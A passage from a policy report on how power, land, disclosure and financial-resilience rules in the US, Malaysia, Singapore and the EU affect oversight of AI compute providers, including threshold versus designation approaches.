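Before the measures could become law, Congress had to publish and pass the final text, and President Trump had to sign it. The White House had contributed wording to the AI Overwatch Act without endorsing the package. Nvidia had helped get an earlier chip measure removed from the previous year's defence bill, but Eastland's sources said the three bills had survived the negotiations this time with few changes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Before news of the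 final agreement, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least two of the measures up to a 65 per cent chance in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*.

If the final text keeps the deadlines in Huizenga's June version and Trump signs it in December, Commerce will have until about July 2027 to report on suitable methods and until December 2027 to issue a final rule. Nvidia and its competitors could export chips for another year before the requirement applies.

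## Infrastructure rules written for other purposes: power, land and resilience

The American rules described so far single out AI chips or the people who use them. A data centre also needs land, electricity and paying customers. Planning authorities, grid operators and bank supervisors each regulate part of this for their own reasons. Their decisions help determine where companies build AI data centres and which cloud providers a regulator oversees.

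### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because it was short of power and water, and lifted the pause in January 2022. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, became the region's main location for new data centres. By December 2024 it had 12 data centres totalling 369.9 megawatts, and developers planned another 28 totalling 898.7 megawatts, according to Knight Frank figures in Asia Financial's *China May be Hit by Malaysia's Move to Slow Data Centre Growth*. Comparable figures from before the pause are hard to find, so the exact growth is uncertain.

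Data centre construction has continued in Malaysia. By November 2026 the country had approved 117 projects that could together draw about 23,500 megawatts, and Johor had roughly 60 per cent of the country's data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026). Only 55 of the 117 projects were operating, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026).

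The pause probably explains only part of this. Singapore still released little capacity after it ended, offering just 300 megawatts for the near term in 2024. If the pause had blocked 300 megawatts and all of it had gone to Johor, it would account for about a quarter of the capacity operating or planned there at the end of 2024. This is a rough guide, because companies may have wanted to build much more than Singapore was willing to supply. But it suggests that Singapore's lasting shortage of land and power mattered more than the three-year pause.

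Johor also had attractions of its own. Asia Financial mentions cheap land and electricity, local demand for AI, and political upheaval in Thailand, a rival location. In 2021 Beijing urged Chinese data-centre operators to expand abroad, and Chinese companies later wanted chips they couldn't import. A fairer test of the pause's effect would be whether Johor and Batam, an Indonesian island also close to Singapore, both grew faster than places farther away.

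By 2025 Malaysia was also slowing new projects because of pressure on its grid and water supply. The pause had therefore helped to move the problem it was meant to solve to Malaysia, although Malaysia has more land and a larger grid to absorb it. The move also left a different government responsible for the data centres. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said in November 2026 that no mechanism required data centres to report even flood damage to the authorities, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心* (2026).

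### The Texas pause on grid approvals

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas regulators to audit every data centre waiting to join the state's main grid, and to approve no more until they had finished. *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had more than 1,800 requests for a total of 474 gigawatts, mostly from data centres. This was more than five times the state's record demand, and The National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* says that nobody expects developers to build all of it. Regulators also lacked basic information. Only 28 of the 377 data-centre companies they had surveyed about power and water replied.

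The pause did not apply to sites that generate all their own power, sites under construction with an approved connection, or sites in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). A developer could therefore avoid the audit by building a power station to supply all of a site's electricity.

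Lawyers noticed this quickly. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) told developers in a hurry to consider alternatives to ERCOT's process. This advice shows that developers had a reason to move, but there seems to be no public count of how many did. Some had planned their own gas plants before August because grid connections were already slow, and a count would have to exclude them.

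The costs suggest that a short pause would not have led many developers to build their own gas plants. Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reports an estimate by the research firm BNEF that the audit could cost the delayed projects up to $15 billion. That is about $300,000 per megawatt, or $30 million for a 100-megawatt data centre. A 100-megawatt gas plant would probably cost more than $100 million, though the developer would then not have to buy electricity.

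Developers would also lose money by leaving the queue. Most large projects had to post a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt in July, or $5 million for 100 megawatts. Under draft rules described in The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a project that withdrew would get back at most a fifth of its deposit. Still, Abbott set no end date for the pause, and a developer that feared a delay of years would have had a much stronger reason to generate its own power.

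Whether such a move would matter depends on the purpose of the pause. A self-powered site adds nothing to the load on the grid, so for grid load *r* in the displacement formula is close to zero. For the neighbours *r* could be above one, because they would have to live with a power station as well as the data centre. The state would also learn less, because a developer that stays off the grid doesn't have to disclose in the audit who owns and controls its project. That information would be useful to anyone who wanted to supervise AI compute.

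Even developers in the queue could perhaps have refused to answer. Holland & Knight's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026) reports that regulators admitted to a Texas House committee that they had no explicit authority over the questions on ownership and community impact and would rely on voluntary statements. The questions also did not cover the customers who would eventually rent the machines.

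Limits on building in the United States could also send projects abroad, though this is so far only a prediction. New York has a statewide moratorium on data centres, and analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank told The Business Times that Malaysia could benefit if American cloud companies faced such limits at home. The BIS rule of November 2026 would help those companies build in Malaysia, because it exempts American-headquartered companies from the new licences for that country.

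### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government planned a law that would require data centres to disclose who operates them, where they are and how many GPUs they bring into the country, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). They would also have to report their electricity use. The government expects to put a bill before Parliament in 2027.

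Johari said companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then shipped them abroad. Malaysia has controlled the export and transit of American AI chips since July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). But an export control is hard to enforce if nobody knows how many chips should still be in the country.

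The disclosure duty would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, as The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports. This limit makes sense if the aim is to reassure Washington, but it would make the law much less useful for overseeing AI, because the government wouldn't learn about Huawei's chips or Nvidia cards below the American thresholds. Tenants that dislike disclosure would also have another reason to choose those products.

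Officials could make only a rough comparison between a site's declared chips and its electricity use. A site with 7,000 H100s would use about 10 megawatts at full load. If the meter showed 7 megawatts, 2,000 chips might have left the country, or the whole site might be running at 70 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that power use also depends on the chip model, the rest of the server and the cooling, and that chips may sit uninstalled for a long time. Meter readings could reveal an almost empty building, but officials would need serial numbers and inspections to find a few hundred missing servers. Johari hasn't said whether the law will provide for either.

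The government also plans to charge data centres for electricity they reserve but don't use, to stop them from tying up grid capacity years before they need it. The charge would also make it more expensive to keep a nearly empty data centre as cover for smuggling.

Some of the operators who would have to make these disclosures don't own any GPUs. A colocation operator rents out space, power and cooling, and its tenants bring their own servers. Suppose a Johor operator leases a hall to a Singapore GPU cloud, which sells capacity to a reseller with a customer in Shanghai. The operator knows the tenant's name and how much electricity the hall uses, but it may never hear of the reseller or the customer. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said in a report by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, republished by The Straits Times, that most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with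 their clients and never previously had to disclose such information.

Johari's ministry admitted in late November that it had no details of operators' customers in China, and unofficial accounts conflict. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance leases about 90 per cent of Johor's computing capacity. But a source familiar with DayOne, the largest known operator there, said that less than 40 per cent of its booked capacity was for ByteDance's TikTok, which used it for ordinary processors instead of AI chips. The source also named Oracle among DayOne's five largest customers. Oracle rents computing to others, so even a complete list of DayOne's tenants wouldn't identify every user. If the new law puts the duty only on the owner of the building, it won't cover the companies that know most about who uses the chips.

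### European rules on cloud providers

The European Union already supervises medium-sized and large cloud companies under its NIS2 Directive, which gives them cybersecurity duties whether or not they rent out AI chips. The table covers two other laws that affect these companies and one proposed law that would.

| Law | Main duty | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Critical technology providers to financial firms accept direct supervision | Providers that financial firms don't rely on |
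| Data Act | Cloud providers let customers switch easily | Who the customer is and what it runs |
| Cloud and AI Development Act (proposed) | Providers prove their independence from foreign control before selling to public bodies | Most private customers, and what any customer runs |

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, exists because a failure at one large cloud provider could stop many banks from working at once. European financial supervisors decide which technology providers are critical by looking at how many financial firms depend on them, for what, and how easily those firms could replace them. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also included Equinix, which mainly rents out data-centre space.

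Supervisors can demand documents from a listed company, inspect its sites and recommend changes. If the company refuses to cooperate with an investigation, they can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. They can't force it to follow a recommendation, but as a last resort national regulators can tell banks to stop using the service. Banks also have to check all their technology providers, whether or not they are on the list.

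The Data Act's cloud rules have applied since September 2025. A customer can leave a provider after at most two months' notice, and the provider normally has 30 days to complete the transfer. From 12 January 2027, the Act as adopted in 2023 also bans switching charges. If a provider charges 5 cents a gigabyte for transfers, a customer moving a petabyte of data would save $50,000.

Easier switching helps competition but also makes displacement easier. If one provider began checking its customers' identities, those who objected could move to another at lower cost. This saving, like the cost of identity checks, would matter mainly to small customers.

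The European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) on 3 June, partly because three non-European companies hold over 70 per cent of the European cloud market. The Act would create four "assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. According to Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026), level 1 would require the provider to store and process data in the EU, and level 2 would require it to show independence from other countries. Level 3 would add European ownership and control, and level 4 would allow no foreign interference.

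A provider could assess itself for level 1, and EU countries would accept a small company's declaration without checking it. Higher levels would require an independent audit, reviewed every year. Public bodies would have to buy services of at least level 1, and of a higher level for activities that matter to public order. The Commission estimates that only 1 per cent of public services need level 4.

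The proposal would let the Commission open level 3 to providers from a foreign country only if that country has no laws that could force a provider to disrupt its service or that impede the supply of "state-of-the-art technologies". American compute rules could make it hard for American companies to qualify. BIS can already cut off chips to a European data centre that serves Chinese customers, and the Remote Access Security Act would give it power over the cloud service itself. Each new American control would strengthen the case for buying from a European provider, at least for governments worried about losing access.

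Irion and Warso (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the proposed law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help European providers grow. Matheson (2026) reports in *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* that the Parliament's two lead negotiators warned of "label shopping" and want accredited auditors to apply common standards. Their draft report of 11 November isn't Parliament's final position. Supporters hope to adopt the law in late 2027.

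The same proposal would also make data centres easier to build, with the aim of tripling the EU's capacity within five to seven years. Each EU country where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone" and decide on permits there within 12 months. The conditions for these zones cover areas such as energy, the environment and fair access to resources, but they wouldn't require a developer to say who would use its chips. Europe could therefore attract projects that other places had paused, while its regulators learned no more about the customers.

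### Whether the AI Act covers compute providers

A cloud company has duties under the AI Act if it develops a model, as Google does, or supplies an AI system. If it only rents out compute, the duties apply to its customers instead.

Some of the Act's rules affect the infrastructure provider indirectly. The developer of a model with systemic risk must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. If the developer rents that infrastructure, its contract with the provider needs to require suitable security. The rules on high-risk systems also require a supplier of tools or services used in such a system to agree in writing to give the system's maker the information it needs. This could apply to a managed training platform, but it is doubtful that it covers the rental of bare machines.

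In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or learning that it will. The cloud provider doesn't have to tell a regulator when a customer approaches that threshold. So the EU still depends on developers to report themselves, a weakness that Heim and colleagues wanted to correct by having providers keep records.

### Naming firms or setting a threshold

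Under DORA, financial supervisors name the providers they will oversee. BIS instead set a limit of 12 million TPP in November 2026 and left operators and suppliers to work out who exceeds it. A government that wanted to supervise compute providers for AI safety could use either method.

Designation burdens small providers less than the BIS rule does. A GPU rental firm with 2,000 chips and no bank customers won't appear on DORA's list, and it can work that out without legal advice. Under the BIS rule, the same firm could need a licence because of one Chinese tenant with 758 H100s, and even if it stayed below the limit, it would need records to prove it. Designation can still reach a small firm if enough banks depend on it. But dependence by banks would be a poor test for AI, because a cluster that trained a dangerous model might have no bank customers.

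A threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* (2026) reports that ERCOT's audit covers ownership and community impact only for data centres that need at least 25 megawatts. A developer wanting 96 megawatts could try to split the project into four 24-megawatt sites. Each site could hold about 17,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under six months at 40 per cent of peak speed. A regulator trying to detect frontier training would therefore need a much lower threshold, though 25 megawatts may be reasonable for a grid operator.

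Under DORA, supervisors screen companies with numerical indicators and then use judgement to decide which are critical, so a company can't be sure of avoiding designation by turning away one more customer. It is more likely to spend money arguing that it isn't critical. DORA also lets providers apply for designation, and some may want it because a bank could find a supervised provider easier to defend to its own regulator.

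DORA also gives banks less reason to avoid listed providers, because a bank that moves from Microsoft to an unlisted cloud must still check its new provider. A list of critical AI compute providers would not discourage developers from moving to unlisted ones in this way unless developers had similar duties wherever they rented.

Designation can be slow. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, lets the Commission impose extra duties on cloud companies that it names as "gatekeepers". The Commission opened investigations into two candidates in November 2025, but had not named any cloud company by June 2026.

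A regulator also has to know who the important providers are. Financial supervisors can find out because banks must submit registers of their technology contracts. No comparable register exists for large compute contracts, so a regulator would probably begin with the best-known clouds and might overlook a private cluster. xAI says it built its Memphis cluster in about four months. A regulator that revised its list once a year could have taken many months to add the company, while a well-chosen threshold would have applied as soon as xAI switched on the machines.
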